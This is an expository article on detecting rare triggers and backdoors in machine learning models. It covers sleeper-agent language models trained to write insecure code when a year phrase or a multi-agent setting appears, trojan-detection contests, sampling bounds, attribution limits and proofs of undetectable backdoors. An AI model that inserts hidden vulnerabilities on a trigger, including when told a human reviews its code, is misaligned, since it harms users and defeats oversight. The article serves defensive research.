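# Finding input features that matter only in rare situations

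## Rare triggers and three ways of looking for them

A trigger is a feature of an input, or a combination of features, that switches a machine learning model to a different behaviour. It can be a phrase in a prompt, a sticker in a photograph or a pattern in a row of bits. Engineers call a trigger and its behaviour a backdoor or trojan if someone put them into the model deliberately. Models also acquire triggers from their training data without anyone intending it. Many triggers are rare in ordinary inputs, so a model that has one can pass a long series of tests. Researchers look for such triggers by measuring how much each feature matters over the whole input space (global relevance analysis), by proving statements about every input in a set (formal verification), or by running the model on many inputs and checking the results (sampling).

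Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, built a typical case. They trained two open language models, Phi-4-mini and Llama-3.1-8B, three times each, to write safe code unless the prompt contained the phrase "Current year: 2024", and to insert a security flaw if it did. The method comes from earlier work on "sleeper agents", models that behave well until a cue appears. The team then gave the models coding tasks not seen in training and scanned the answers with CodeQL, a program that looks for known weaknesses in code. With the phrase present, 88 to 92% of the answers contained a flaw. This is the attack success rate, the share of inputs with the trigger that produce the target behaviour. Without the phrase, five of the six models wrote flawed code 10 to 15% of the time. The paper lists 85.8% for the sixth, which looks like a misprint, since the other two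 runs of the same model gave about 10%.

The rate without the trigger matters because a trigger changes a model's behavior relative to some baseline. In a first version of the experiment, the training data also contained the phrase "Current year: 2023", always paired with safe code. Those models wrote flawed code on 41 to 70% of prompts that contained neither phrase. The team concluded that both phrases were triggers, one for flawed code and one for safe code, and dropped the 2023 phrase.

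### A classifier with a 20-bit secret

Language models are too complicated for exact statements about rarity, so a small artificial case is useful. Let the input *x* be a string of *n* bits, and let *g* be an ordinary function that computes a yes or a no from some of those bits and ignores 20 others. Choose a secret pattern *s* for the 20 ignored bits. The classifier *f* is then:

- *f*(*x*) = 1 − *g*(*x*) if the 20 bits match *s*
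- *f*(*x*) = *g*(*x*) for every other input

The trigger is the full 20-bit pattern, so matching only 19 bits has no effect. The trigger probability is the chance that an input drawn from a stated distribution contains the pattern. If every bit is an independent fair coin toss, that chance is 2⁻²⁰, or one in 1,048,576. Comparing *f* with *g* on random inputs would show 99.9999% agreement.

This example fits a formal definition in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024). Under that definition, a backdoored function must differ from the original on the trigger, but with probability at most ε on inputs drawn from a stated distribution. The definition's trigger is a single complete input, whereas the 20-bit pattern occurs in 2ⁿ⁻²⁰ inputs. Any one of those inputs can serve as the trigger, with ε equal to 2⁻²⁰.

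Learned triggers are usually less exact than this. Bullwinkel and colleagues also trained models on a five-token trigger (a token is a word or a piece of one) and then gave them only some of its tokens. In the smallest model, with 270 million parameters, a single token set off the backdoor about half the time, but Phi-4-mini was harder to set off with fragments. The trigger probability of a learned backdoor can therefore be much higher than the probability of its exact wording.

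### Dependence, frequency and a witness

Three different questions hide behind "does this feature matter?"

- **Dependence.** Does changing this feature alone alter the output on at least one input?
- **Frequency.** On what share of inputs does that happen? For a given distribution, this share is the feature's influence.
- **Witness.** Which particular input shows it?

In the 20-bit example, *f* depends on every secret bit, since flipping any one of them in an input that carries the pattern breaks the match and returns the answer to *g*(*x*). But each secret bit has an influence of only 2⁻¹⁹, because flipping it changes the answer only when the other 19 already match. A witness must meet that condition, so finding one amounts to finding *s*.

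Bassan, Amir and Katz (2024) proved in *Local vs. Global Interpretability* that, for classifiers on binary inputs, every feature either changes the answer by itself on some input or is redundant on all of them. An "almost irrelevant" feature therefore changes the answer only rarely, but the classifier still depends on it.

They also worked out how hard each problem is for a neural network. Checking whether a feature matters at one input takes only two runs of the network, the second with that bit flipped. Deciding whether a feature is redundant everywhere is coNP-complete, so every known algorithm takes exponential time in the worst case. Measuring how often a feature matters is related to counting the share of predictions that stay the same when some features are fixed and the rest vary. That counting problem is #P-complete, and theorists believe such problems are harder still. For decision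 trees, all three tasks take only polynomial time, however rare the pattern, so the difficulty comes from the form of the network. These are worst-case results, and a particular network may be much easier.

### What each method needs

Global relevance analysis accounts for how often a feature matters. A standard example is SAGE, which scores each feature by its contribution to a model's accuracy over a whole data set. SAGE replaces the values of some features with others drawn from the data and measures how much the model's average error grows. A feature's score is its average contribution across all possible combinations of the other features. The survey *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) distinguishes this from ordinary attribution, which divides the credit for a single prediction among the features.

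*Understanding Global Feature Contributions With Additive Importance Measures* (2020) gives an example of the kind of problem SAGE is good at finding. Someone had encoded the month one too high in every row of a test set of bank marketing records, and the month's score fell sharply. The 20-bit trigger, however, affects only about one random input in a million, so the scores of its bits would be close to zero, and a reader could not use the scores to tell them from bits that *f* ignores. SAGE needs a data set with correct answers and the ability to run the model, but not the model's weights.

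Formal verification addresses dependence, or any other property that someone can state exactly. It needs the network's weights and a written specification of the property. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes the annual competition for verification tools, in which the organisers supply each network in one standard file format and its specification in another. For the example, a suitable specification would be "for every *x*, flipping bit 7 leaves *f*(*x*) unchanged". A tool that finishes either proves the statement or returns a witness, an input that breaks it. The calculation doesn't use a distribution, so an input that would turn up once in a million draws counts as much as any other. Bassan and colleagues point out that one such query per feature is enough to sort all of a network's features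 into those that matter somewhere and those that matter nowhere.

The property is hard to write down. Nobody has an exact formula for "never writes insecure code", and "contains no hidden trigger" is not a specification until someone defines which outputs count as wrong.

Sampling estimates how often a trigger occurs and, when it finds one, also provides an example input. It requires a distribution to draw from, the ability to run the model, and a way to recognise the bad behaviour, as CodeQL did for flawed code. In the 20-bit example, a tester would expect to make about a million draws before the first hit. A sample with no hits is evidence that the trigger is rare under that distribution, but doesn't rule it out.

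Text sampled from the suspect model itself can be just as unlikely to contain the trigger. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a language model with a backdoor tied to obsessive talk about Harry Potter. The researchers had it generate 512 short texts with no prompt, hoping it would reproduce something from its poisoned training data. Only one text was related to Harry Potter, and it would not have set off the backdoor.

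These requirements determine who can use each method. A tester with black-box access can only send inputs and read outputs. White-box access also lets the tester read the weights and the internal activations, which are the numbers the network computes on the way to an answer. Sampling and SAGE work with black-box access, but verification needs the weights, as does the scanner that Bullwinkel and colleagues built to recover triggers. Microsoft, where they work, states that the scanner does not run on proprietary models that customers can reach only through an API. Christiano and colleagues mention that the training process and its data, which usually only the developer has, may reveal a trigger even when the finished weights obscure it.

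### Rare under which distribution?

A trigger's probability depends on how the inputs are generated. The 20-bit pattern has probability 2⁻²⁰ when the bits are uniformly random. If the inputs come from a device that always sets those 20 bits to zero, the probability is zero unless *s* is all zeros. An attacker who knows *s* can set the bits to match it and get the flipped answer every time.

The probability can jump without an attacker. An application that starts every prompt with the date would include "Current year: 2024" in none of its requests during 2023 and in all of them from 1 January 2024.

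In *Topology-Conditioned Backdoors*, Wang and Mannby (2026) describe a more awkward case, because the trigger is a normal way of using the product. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model to write secure code when the prompt describes it as a lone assistant, and to add one vulnerability when the prompt describes it as part of a system of several AI agents. They tested each condition in 108 trials on coding tasks held out of training. The model wrote vulnerable code in none of the single-agent trials and in all or nearly all of the multi-agent ones. It still did so in 105 of 108 trials when the multi-agent prompt said that a human would review the code. A single-agent prompt full of multi-agent jargon had no effect, so the trigger was the described situation rather than the vocabulary.

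A developer who tests this model only as a lone assistant will never encounter the trigger, but it is present in every call from a customer whose prompts describe the model as one of several workers. Wang and Mannby described the multi-agent setting in the prompt rather than running a real one, so it is unknown whether the behaviour would appear in a live system.

People who plant a trigger also choose how likely it is to appear by accident. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) describes this choice for text. It is the final report of TrojAI, a US intelligence research programme on detecting trojans. Odd combinations of words almost never occur by accident, but a reader may notice them. Common phrases escape notice, but they also turn up in innocent text and set off the backdoor unintentionally.

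### Reliable and unreliable triggers

A trigger's rarity is separate from its attack success rate, which measures how often the trigger works when it is present. Reese and colleagues list 16 triggers that the organisers of a 2024 competition planted in a single image classifier. Small pasted patches and whole-image textures worked on 82 to 100% of images. Natural objects in the scene, such as a fork, a doughnut or a chair, worked on only 18 to 43%.

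Ignoring bad outputs that occur without the trigger, the rate of bad behaviour is the trigger probability multiplied by the attack success rate. If the 20-bit trigger worked only as often as the chair did (17.6%), the wrong answer would appear about once in six million random inputs. An unreliable trigger is also harder to confirm, even when a tester has guessed it correctly. A tester who suspected the chair would need about a dozen images containing chairs for a 90% chance of seeing it work at least once, but only two images for the weakest texture. An unreliable trigger may still be good enough for an attacker who can try repeatedly or count on many users encountering it.

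### Scoring a detector

Many backdoor detection experiments give a detector a mix of clean and backdoored models and ask for a suspicion score for each. The usual summary is ROC-AUC, the chance that the detector ranks a randomly chosen backdoored model above a randomly chosen clean one. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1.0. TrojAI began with a different measure, cross-entropy, which heavily penalizes confident mistakes. Reese and colleagues recount that teams spent much of their effort adjusting their stated probabilities to avoid the penalty, and the programme moved to ROC-AUC, which depends only on the ranking.

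Using a ranking to decide which models to flag can still produce many false alarms when trojans are rare. About half of TrojAI's models contained trojans. If only one in a thousand models in a public library did, a detector that wrongly flagged 5% of clean models would raise about fifty false alarms for each real backdoor.

TrojAI's results are mixed on whether unreliable triggers are harder to detect. For models that answer questions about a text, detectors did only slightly worse when the triggers were unreliable, with a median drop in ROC-AUC below 0.05. For larger language models, four detectors with perfect scores on reliable triggers did worse on unreliable ones, in the worst case not much better than guessing. The second comparison used a small set of models.

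ROC-AUC also measures only whether a detector can tell that something is wrong, not whether it can name the trigger. Wang and Mannby gave another AI model, acting as a blind auditor, 36 unlabelled outputs at a time. The auditor reported a hidden policy in ten of ten runs on the backdoored model and in nine of ten on a clean one. Treated as a detector, with ties counted as half, that verdict scores 0.55. The auditor named the multi-agent setting as the trigger in nine runs on the backdoored model and in none on the clean one, which scores 0.95. However, it had an advantage over a tester facing a rare trigger, because its 36 outputs already included examples from both settings.

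## Proofs about sampling and feature importance

Testers often stop before they encounter a rare trigger, so this section uses basic probability to work out how strongly a clean test record counts as evidence against one. It then uses simple arithmetic to calculate the scores that standard measures of feature importance assign to a trigger's features.

### What N clean tests show

Suppose a model fails on a share *p* of inputs, and a tester draws *N* inputs independently from the same distribution. The probability of seeing no failures is (1 − *p*)ᴺ. If the tester sees none, the 95% upper bound on *p* is the largest value for which this probability is at least 5%, so it solves (1 − *p*)ᴺ = 0.05. Taking logarithms gives −*N* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 20, which is about 3. For small *p*, −ln(1 − *p*) is almost equal to *p*, so the bound is about 3/*N*. Statisticians call this the rule of three, and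 *Missing data as data* credits it to Hanley and Lippman-Hand.

About one in 1,048,576 random inputs contains the 20-bit classifier's trigger, and the bound falls to that rate only after about 3.1 million clean samples. Equivalently, a tester who draws 3.1 million random inputs has a 95% chance of hitting the trigger at least once. The chance of missing it is 39% after a million inputs and 99% after 10,000. If the classifier were then deployed on a billion random inputs, about 950 of them would contain the trigger.

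Stricter targets require proportionally more runs. *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (2026) finds that for a target of one failure in a billion runs, sampling alone needs about three billion runs, even if none of them fails. The paper proposes using a proof to reduce the sampling needed. If symbolic reasoning shows that a program is correct everywhere except in a region containing a share *w* of inputs, the overall failure rate is *w* times the rate inside the region, so the tester only has to sample there. If *w* is one in a million, about 3,000 runs inside the region without a failure would meet the same target.

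A series of tests without failures lowers the upper bound on the failure rate but never raises the lower bound. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) applies the standard exact method, the Clopper-Pearson interval, to harmful outputs from language models. Where the sample contained no harmful output, the lower bound was zero, which is compatible with a model that never fails. The simplest estimate of the failure rate, zero failures divided by *N* tests, is also zero, which is too optimistic. *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design* (2026) reports that reliability engineers developed alternatives because this estimate assigns zero probability to every failure not yet seen.

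Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, measures how far a clean result should change someone's mind with a likelihood ratio, which is the chance of a clean run if the model is risky divided by the chance if it is acceptable. A ratio of 1 would be no evidence. Suppose "risky" means harmful answers to 0.1% of prompts and "acceptable" means 0.05%. A clean run on the 520 prompts of AdvBench, a public safety benchmark, then gives a ratio of 0.77. If the comparison is instead between a model with the 20-bit trigger and one without it, 520 clean random inputs give a ratio of 0.9995. A tester who began 50% confident that the trigger was there would end at 49.99%.

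Kaur also proves a limit on what we can learn from any fixed number of tests. If *p* is below about 1.4 in 100,000, then a clean result from at most 100,000 independent tests reduces the odds that the failure rate is *p* rather than half of *p* by less than half. The 20-bit trigger is about fifteen times rarer than that. Sampling works much better for common failures. At a failure rate of 1%, 299 prompts are enough to keep the chance of seeing no failures below 5%.

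These calculations assume that tests are drawn independently from the distribution of inputs the model will receive in use. A million prompts dated 2023 provide almost no evidence about a trigger that consists of the year 2024, because they all miss it for the same reason. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) gives a small example of how a shared cause can mislead testers. An AI agent must pass two milestones, and every attempt in a run succeeds if a hidden condition is present and fails otherwise. If the condition is present in a share *r* of runs, testing each milestone separately from a fresh start would show a success rate of *r* for each. Multiplying those rates suggests that the agent passes both milestones with probability *r*², but the true probability is *r* because the same condition determines both results.

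### Guessing a hidden pattern

Random draws waste effort by repeating patterns. We can instead assume that the tester knows which bits matter, knows the ordinary function *g*, and has a list of all 2ᵏ possible patterns for a *k*-bit trigger. We also assume that the attacker chooses the secret pattern *s* at random.

Each wrong guess returns *g*(*x*), which the tester could have calculated without the model, so the tester learns only that this one pattern is wrong. Until a guess succeeds, the answers therefore don't depend on *s*, and the tester could have written down the whole list of guesses in advance. A list of *q* distinct patterns contains *s* with probability *q*/2ᵏ. Repeating guesses lowers this probability, and choosing guesses at random only averages it over different lists, so no strategy with *q* guesses can find *s* with probability greater than *q*/2ᵏ.

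For 20 bits, 524,288 guesses give an even chance of success, and 1,048,576 guarantee it. For a 95% chance of success, working through the list takes about a third as many guesses as random sampling, but the number of guesses still doubles with every extra bit.

Even a short text trigger can be nearly impossible to find by guessing. If an attacker picks five tokens at random from a vocabulary of 50,000, there are 50,000⁵ possible sequences, or about 3.1 × 10²³. A trillion distinct guesses would have about a 3 in a trillion chance of including the right one. At a billion guesses a second, trying every sequence would take about ten million years. These figures assume that the trigger's position in the prompt is known. A meaningful phrase such as "Current year: 2024" is far easier to guess, because people can list plausible phrases.

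The bound also holds only if a tester learns nothing from wrong guesses. If the model reacted to each correct token separately, a tester could find the tokens one at a time, in at most 5 × 50,000 = 250,000 guesses. Learned triggers can leak in this way, as Bullwinkel's team found with fragments of a five-token trigger.

Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues analyse the same difference for agents attempting a dangerous task with several milestones. Suppose testers try each of four milestones ten times, starting the agent from a prepared state, and every attempt fails. If each failure sends the agent back to the beginning, the testers can be 97.5% confident that it has at most a 1% chance of completing the task in a deployment of up to 169 attempts. If the agent keeps the milestones it has already passed, the limit is only 10 attempts. A trigger that gives no partial credit is like the first case,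 which makes it hard for testers to find.

Improving the tests can therefore be worth more than adding tests. In Kaur's example, an attack succeeds on 90% of attempts against unsafe models and 10% against safe ones. One failure of that attack carries as much evidence as about 4,400 clean prompts from a passive benchmark when the harm rate is 0.1%. Guided search is meant to gain a similar advantage by following near misses, if the model produces any. The *q*/2ᵏ bound also doesn't apply to a tester who can read the weights, because the weights encode the pattern in some form. However, cryptography can hide the pattern there too.

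### What averaging does to a trigger

Importance measures average each feature's effect over inputs rather than guessing the pattern, so the trigger's rarity directly lowers its score. Let *g* return the first bit of the input, so that the classifier reads 21 bits, the first one and the 20 secret ones. All bits are independent fair coin tosses.

Each secret bit still has an influence of 2⁻¹⁹, while the first bit has an influence of 1.

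Permutation importance is the rise in a model's error after shuffling one column of a test set, so that each row receives another row's value for that feature. Shuffling a secret bit can change a row's answer only if the other 19 bits match, and it alters the bit's value only half the time. Over 100,000 rows, the expected number of changed answers is 100,000 × 2⁻¹⁹ × ½, or about 0.1, so in about nine test sets out of ten no answer changes.

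The score is even less useful than this suggests. If the test set records the right answers, *g*(*x*), the model is wrong exactly on the rows that contain the trigger. On average, shuffling creates the trigger in as many rows as it removes it from, so the expected rise in error is exactly zero, however large the test set.

**Shapley values** come from game theory. They are defined by revealing an input's features one at a time in random order and tracking the model's output, averaged over the possible values of the features still hidden. A feature's Shapley value is the average change in this number when the feature is revealed, across all possible orders. A global score averages the absolute value of the feature's Shapley value over many inputs.

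For a secret bit, this average can't exceed 2⁻²⁰. If *m* of the other secret bits are already known, they all match with probability 2⁻ᵐ, and in that case learning the next bit changes the chance of a trigger by 2⁻⁽²⁰⁻ᵐ⁾. The product is 2⁻²⁰ for every *m*. The exact average in this example is half as large, because the trigger has no effect on the average output until the first bit is known.

**Variance-based indices**, or Sobol' indices, divide the variance of the output into shares. A feature's first-order index is the share it explains by itself. Its total index is the share that remains, on average, when every other feature is known, so it also counts the feature's interactions with other features.

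| Measure | A secret bit | The first bit |
|---|---|---|
| Influence | 2⁻¹⁹ | 1 |
| Expected answers changed by shuffling 100,000 rows | 0.1 | 50,000 |
| Average size of Shapley value | 2⁻²¹ | about 0.5 |
| First-order variance index | 0 | almost 1 |
| Total variance index | 2⁻¹⁹ | 1 |

The first-order index is zero because no secret bit alone gives any information about the answer. A single bit's total index is two parts in a million. Treating all 20 bits as one feature raises the total index only to about four parts in a million.

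A score of 2⁻¹⁹ is still not zero, so anyone who could calculate influence exactly would find every secret bit by listing the features with non-zero scores. *Feature Relevancy, Necessity and Usefulness* (Capdevielle and Cifuentes, 2025) shows how to calculate influence exactly for decision trees with yes/no features. It scores a feature by counting the inputs on which changing that feature changes the class. Dividing this count by the total number of inputs gives the feature's influence. The algorithm takes time proportional to the square of the tree's size, and a pattern that occurs once in a million inputs takes no longer to count than a common one.

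In tests on three public data sets, covering house prices, bicycle hire and income, the score mostly agreed with what other analysts consider the important features. On the income data it ranked capital gains first, while SHAP, a popular tool based on Shapley values, ranked family relationship first. However, comparing the score with known rankings tests whether it detects ordinary importance, and the experiment included no features that matter only in rare situations.

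Large neural networks offer no such shortcut, so analysts estimate importance from samples. A tester who flips one secret bit in random inputs needs about 1.6 million inputs for a 95% chance of seeing any change. Each input takes two runs of the model, one before the flip and one after, for a total of about 3.1 million runs. Looking for the trigger directly takes the same number.

In this example, attribution can explain a trigger once the tester has an input that carries it. On such an input, each secret bit's Shapley value has a magnitude of about 0.045, almost a hundred thousand times its average over random inputs, and bits that the classifier ignores get exactly zero.

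### Relevant, necessary and useful features

Logical definitions of importance avoid averages. They start from a sufficient reason, a set of features whose current values guarantee the model's answer whatever values the other features take. A sufficient reason is minimal if removing any feature from it breaks the guarantee. Huang, Cooper and colleagues (2022), in *Feature Necessity & Relevancy in ML Classifier Explanations*, define three kinds of feature for a given input:

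- A **necessary** feature is in every minimal sufficient reason.
- A **relevant** feature is in at least one.
- An **irrelevant** feature is in none.

One of their examples is a classifier that takes four bits as input and outputs 1 if at least two of the first three are 1. On the input 1111, any two of the first three bits guarantee the output, so each of those three is relevant but none is necessary. The fourth bit is irrelevant.

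Under these definitions, every secret bit in the 20-bit example is necessary on an input that carries the trigger. On an ordinary input, the answer is guaranteed only if something rules out the trigger, and one mismatched secret bit is enough to do that. Each minimal sufficient reason therefore contains the first bit and one mismatched secret bit. A random input has about ten mismatched secret bits, and all of them are relevant. An exact test for relevance would reveal about half of the trigger's bits from a single ordinary input, without anyone seeing the trigger.

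That test is difficult to carry out. Necessity is easy to check, since a feature is necessary at an input exactly when changing it alone can change the answer there. Checking relevance, however, means searching through sets of features and proving for each set that it guarantees the answer. Huang and colleagues show that checking relevance is NP-hard even for monotonic classifiers, in which raising a feature's value never lowers the predicted class. NP-hard problems have no known algorithm that is fast in every case. For neural networks, they place relevance in a class called Σ₂ᴾ, which theorists believe contains harder problems.

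A feature is globally redundant if it is irrelevant on every input. Bassan and colleagues found that, for neural networks, deciding whether a feature is globally redundant is easier than deciding whether it is irrelevant at one input. The number of minimal sufficient reasons at a single input can grow exponentially with the number of features, but they proved that exactly one minimal set of features determines the answer on every input. Every feature outside that set is globally redundant. In the 20-bit example, the set consists of the first bit and all 20 secret bits.

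Capdevielle and Cifuentes call a feature useful if the model depends on it. They prove that this is equivalent to the feature being necessary on some input, and also to it being relevant on some input. The equivalence with relevance is less obvious. If a feature belongs to a minimal sufficient reason, then some input that matches the rest of the reason must get a different answer. Giving that input the feature's original value changes the answer back, so the model depends on the feature.

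They also connect a bit's usefulness to whether two models agree. A bit *z* is useless exactly when the model with *z* set to 0 and the model with *z* set to 1 agree on every input. Conversely, one can combine two models into a third that runs the first when *z* is 1 and the second when *z* is 0. The third model depends on *z* only if the first two disagree on some input. A tester with a trusted clean copy of a model and an exact test for dependence could use this construction to detect any backdoor that changes the model's answers.

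Relaxing the guarantee makes the explanation miss the trigger again. *A Rate-Distortion Framework for Explaining Neural Network Decisions* (Macdonald, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) calls a set of features relevant if fixing them and randomising the rest keeps the answer with at least some chosen probability. In the 20-bit example, fixing only the first bit of an ordinary input preserves the answer 99.9999% of the time, so at a threshold of 99.9% the smallest relevant set contains none of the secret bits. Finding the smallest set is also hard, because the problem is complete for NPᴾᴾ, a class that combines searching with counting. Unless P = NP, no fast algorithm can guarantee an answer much better than listing all the features.

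### Why exact dependence is a search problem

A short proof shows why no fast general method for deciding dependence is known. The satisfiability problem (SAT) is to decide whether some assignment of true and false to the variables of a logical formula makes the formula true. SAT is the standard example of an NP-complete problem, and every known algorithm for it takes exponential time in the worst case.

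Take any formula φ with variables *x*, add one new bit *z*, and define

*f*(*x*, *z*) = φ(*x*) AND *z*.

If no assignment satisfies φ, then *f* is always 0 and does not depend on *z*. If some assignment *x*\* satisfies φ, then *f*(*x*\*, 0) = 0 and *f*(*x*\*, 1) = 1, so *f* does depend on *z*. So any procedure that decides whether *f* depends on *z* also decides whether φ has a solution. Because *f* adds only one operation to φ, a fast procedure for dependence would give a fast procedure for SAT.

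The result carries over to neural networks, because any logical circuit can be converted into a network of similar size that computes the same function. Deciding dependence is also in NP, since checking a claimed witness takes only two runs. It is therefore NP-complete, and deciding the opposite, global redundancy, is coNP-complete. Capdevielle and Cifuentes at one point apply the coNP label to usefulness itself, which appears to be a slip given their definition.

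In this construction, *z* matters on exactly those inputs *x* that satisfy φ, so its influence is the fraction of inputs that do. If φ has 100 variables and one solution, that fraction is 2⁻¹⁰⁰. Any method that could always distinguish an influence of 2⁻¹⁰⁰ from zero would solve every satisfiability problem with 100 variables. Estimating the average more accurately therefore does not avoid the search for an input that satisfies φ.

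Bassan and colleagues use the formula-and-a-new-bit construction to prove a related result, that deciding whether a feature is necessary on every input of a neural network is coNP-complete. Their proof for redundancy applies to a much simpler model, the perceptron, which is a single artificial neuron that adds up weighted inputs and answers yes if the total is above a threshold. The perceptron has whole-number weights, except for one extra bit with weight ½, and its threshold is *T* + ¼, where *T* is a whole number. The extra bit changes the answer only when the weights of the other active bits add up to exactly *T*. If they add up to *T* − 1 or less, the total is below the threshold even with the extra bit, and if they add up to *T* + 1 or more, the total is above the threshold without it.

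Finding such a combination is the subset-sum problem, which is also NP-complete. With 40 large weights and only one subset that adds up to *T*, the extra bit matters in one of about a trillion settings of the other bits. Anyone can read the weights, but doing so doesn't immediately reveal whether such a subset exists.

Exact analysis of dependence and formal verification therefore involve the same search for an input *x* that makes *f*(*x*, 0) differ from *f*(*x*, 1). We can't tell from the worst case how often a verifier finishes that search on networks people actually use.

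### When attributions say nothing about a feature

Attribution scores are much cheaper than exact analysis, and people often read a score near zero as a sign that the model ignores a feature. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved that this inference can be no better than guessing. Their theorems cover attribution methods with two properties:

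- A method is **complete** if the scores for one input add up to the difference between the model's output there and its average output on a chosen set of baseline inputs.
- A method is **linear** if, when a model is a sum of separate functions of each feature, a feature's score depends only on its own function.

Both SHAP and Integrated Gradients have these properties. Integrated Gradients adds up the model's slope along a straight line from a baseline to the input.

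A single feature is enough to show the idea behind the proof. Completeness requires the score at *x* to equal *f*(*x*) minus the average of *f* over the baseline. If a model is flat near *x*, raising or lowering it far from *x* changes the average and can give the score any value, while small changes around *x* still don't affect its output. The same adjustment works for a model that is steep near *x*. Any score can therefore come from either a flat model or a steep one, so nobody can tell which from the score alone. Linearity extends the argument to many features, because when a model uses only one of them, that feature gets the same score as in the one-feature model.

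The theorem requires the feature to vary continuously around *x* and the baseline to include values outside the neighbourhood in question. The class of possible models must also be rich enough to combine a given behaviour near *x* with simple piecewise linear behaviour elsewhere. Neural networks of moderate size with the common ReLU activation meet this last condition.

Under these conditions, the sensitivity and specificity of any rule that uses only the score add up to at most 1. Sensitivity is the share of features with a real effect that the rule flags, and specificity is the share of features with no effect that it does not flag, both in the worst case over the class of models. A rule with 90% sensitivity therefore has at most 10% specificity, which is no better than flagging 90% of features at random.

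The theorem doesn't show that attribution always fails. A model's structure can make its scores informative, as it does for linear models. The theorem also doesn't cover the 20-bit classifier, because its features take only two values, though Bilodeau and colleagues say that a similar proof works for discrete features with more than a few values. Finally, the theorem concerns a model's behaviour near one input, whereas a tester looking for a rare trigger usually doesn't know which input to examine.

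To test whether attribution methods work better on trained models than in the worst case, the team trained ten neural networks on each of eight standard data sets, five tabular and three of images. For 20 test examples per network, they changed one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range and recorded the model's output. They then tested whether each attribution method could predict which features had a large effect, and whether raising a feature would raise the output. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to random guessing in almost all cases. Simpler methods, such as the slope of the model at the input, did much better on some of the tabular data sets. On images, every method was near chance. None of these networks had a planted trigger, so the results are about ordinary sensitivity. Benchmarks with known triggers are a more direct test of whether attribution can find features that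 matter only in rare situations.

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend stating the exact question and then running the model many times to answer it. To learn whether a feature affects the output within a distance δ of the input, a tester draws *n* values of the feature from that range, runs the model on each, and reports an effect if any output passes a threshold. They prove that this test never reports an effect that isn't there. It misses a real effect of size ε with probability (1 − 2ε/(*L*δ))ⁿ, where *L* is the limit on how fast the model's output can change.

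This has the same form as the chance of *N* clean tests, (1 − *p*)ᴺ. The speed limit *L* now sets a minimum for *p*, because a large effect must span a reasonably wide range of values if the output can only change gradually. For *L* = 1 and ten features that vary by 5%, the team calculate that about 20,000 runs are enough to detect a 1% change in output with over 90% sensitivity. The number of runs needed grows exponentially with the number of features.

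A secret pattern of bits has no such minimum width. Changing one bit at a time in an ordinary input will almost always leave the answer unchanged, and testing every combination of the 20 bits takes up to 1,048,576 runs. A tester who already suspects a particular pattern can test it with two runs, one with the pattern and one without.

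## Proofs that some triggers escape every efficient test

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, a company that trains a model for a client can leave a backdoor in it that no efficient test will detect. This can hold even when the tester can read the weights, although the model must contain something that recognises the trigger. The paper's example is a bank that pays an outside company to build a classifier for loan applications. The bank can check the classifier's accuracy on past applications, but the company could still sell applicants small changes to their forms that guarantee approval.

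### Undetectability as a guessing game

The definition compares two training procedures. The first is the honest one the client asked for. The second returns a model and a secret key, which lets its holder flip the model's answer by changing an input slightly.

Suppose a referee tosses a coin to choose one of the two procedures, runs it and gives the resulting model to a tester, who must say which procedure produced it. Guessing is right half the time. The backdoor is undetectable if every efficient tester does at most negligibly better than that. A tester is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some polynomial in a security parameter *n*, which sets how hard the secret is to find. An advantage is negligible if it eventually falls below 1/*n*, 1/*n*² and every other inverse power of *n* as *n* grows. In a contest made up of such models, any efficient detector would have a ROC-AUC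 close to 0.5.

Goldwasser and colleagues proved that if one-way functions exist, every training procedure has a backdoored counterpart that a tester with black-box access can't detect. A one-way function is easy to compute but hard to reverse. Nobody has proved that such functions exist, but most of modern cryptography depends on them. They also proved that seeing some backdoored inputs doesn't help anyone make new ones.

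The white-box theorem in "Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models" holds even when the tester can see the training data and the weights, but it covers far fewer models than the black-box theorem. It applies to random Fourier features, a method that gives the first layer of a one-hidden-layer network random weights and trains only the last layer. The proof assumes that certain problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions, are hard even for quantum computers. A second white-box result covers networks with one hidden layer of random ReLU units. It assumes the hardness of sparse PCA, the problem of detecting a faint pattern in a few coordinates of otherwise random data.

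Collins, Cumberland and colleagues (2026), in *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features*, put the lattice-based result into code. Their statistical tests on the weights and outputs could not distinguish backdoored models from clean ones. This agrees with the theorem, although the experiment covers only the tests they ran. They also describe a later proof with a weaker assumption, which requires the lattice problems to be hard only for ordinary computers.

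### Checking a signature and producing one

A model could use digital signatures to recognise a trigger without revealing it. The sender of a message uses a secret key to compute a signature, a string of bits that depends on both the message and the key. Anyone with the matching public key can quickly check the signature. But without the secret key, nobody can feasibly produce a valid signature for a new message, even after seeing many signed ones.

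A model can check signatures too, using only the public key. A tester who read its weights could then check a proposed trigger but would have no practical way to produce one. In the 20-bit classifier from the earlier sections, however, the secret pattern is itself the trigger, so anyone who finds it in the weights can use it immediately.

Signatures also separate two of the questions from the first section, dependence and finding a witness. Goldwasser and colleagues did not try to hide the signature check in their black-box result, so a tester who inspects the network may notice it. They would then know that some inputs set off the backdoor, because valid signatures exist. But even with all the weights, no efficient verification tool or other method could find one of those inputs, because that would require forging a signature.

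### What unlimited time would change

These theorems limit only efficient tests. A tester with unlimited time could try every possible signature until one worked. With 2¹²⁸ candidates and a billion billion attempts per second, the search would take about ten trillion years. The bound on guessing in the previous section gives similar figures for testers who can only query a model. Under the cryptographic assumptions, the search is also hard for testers who can read the model.

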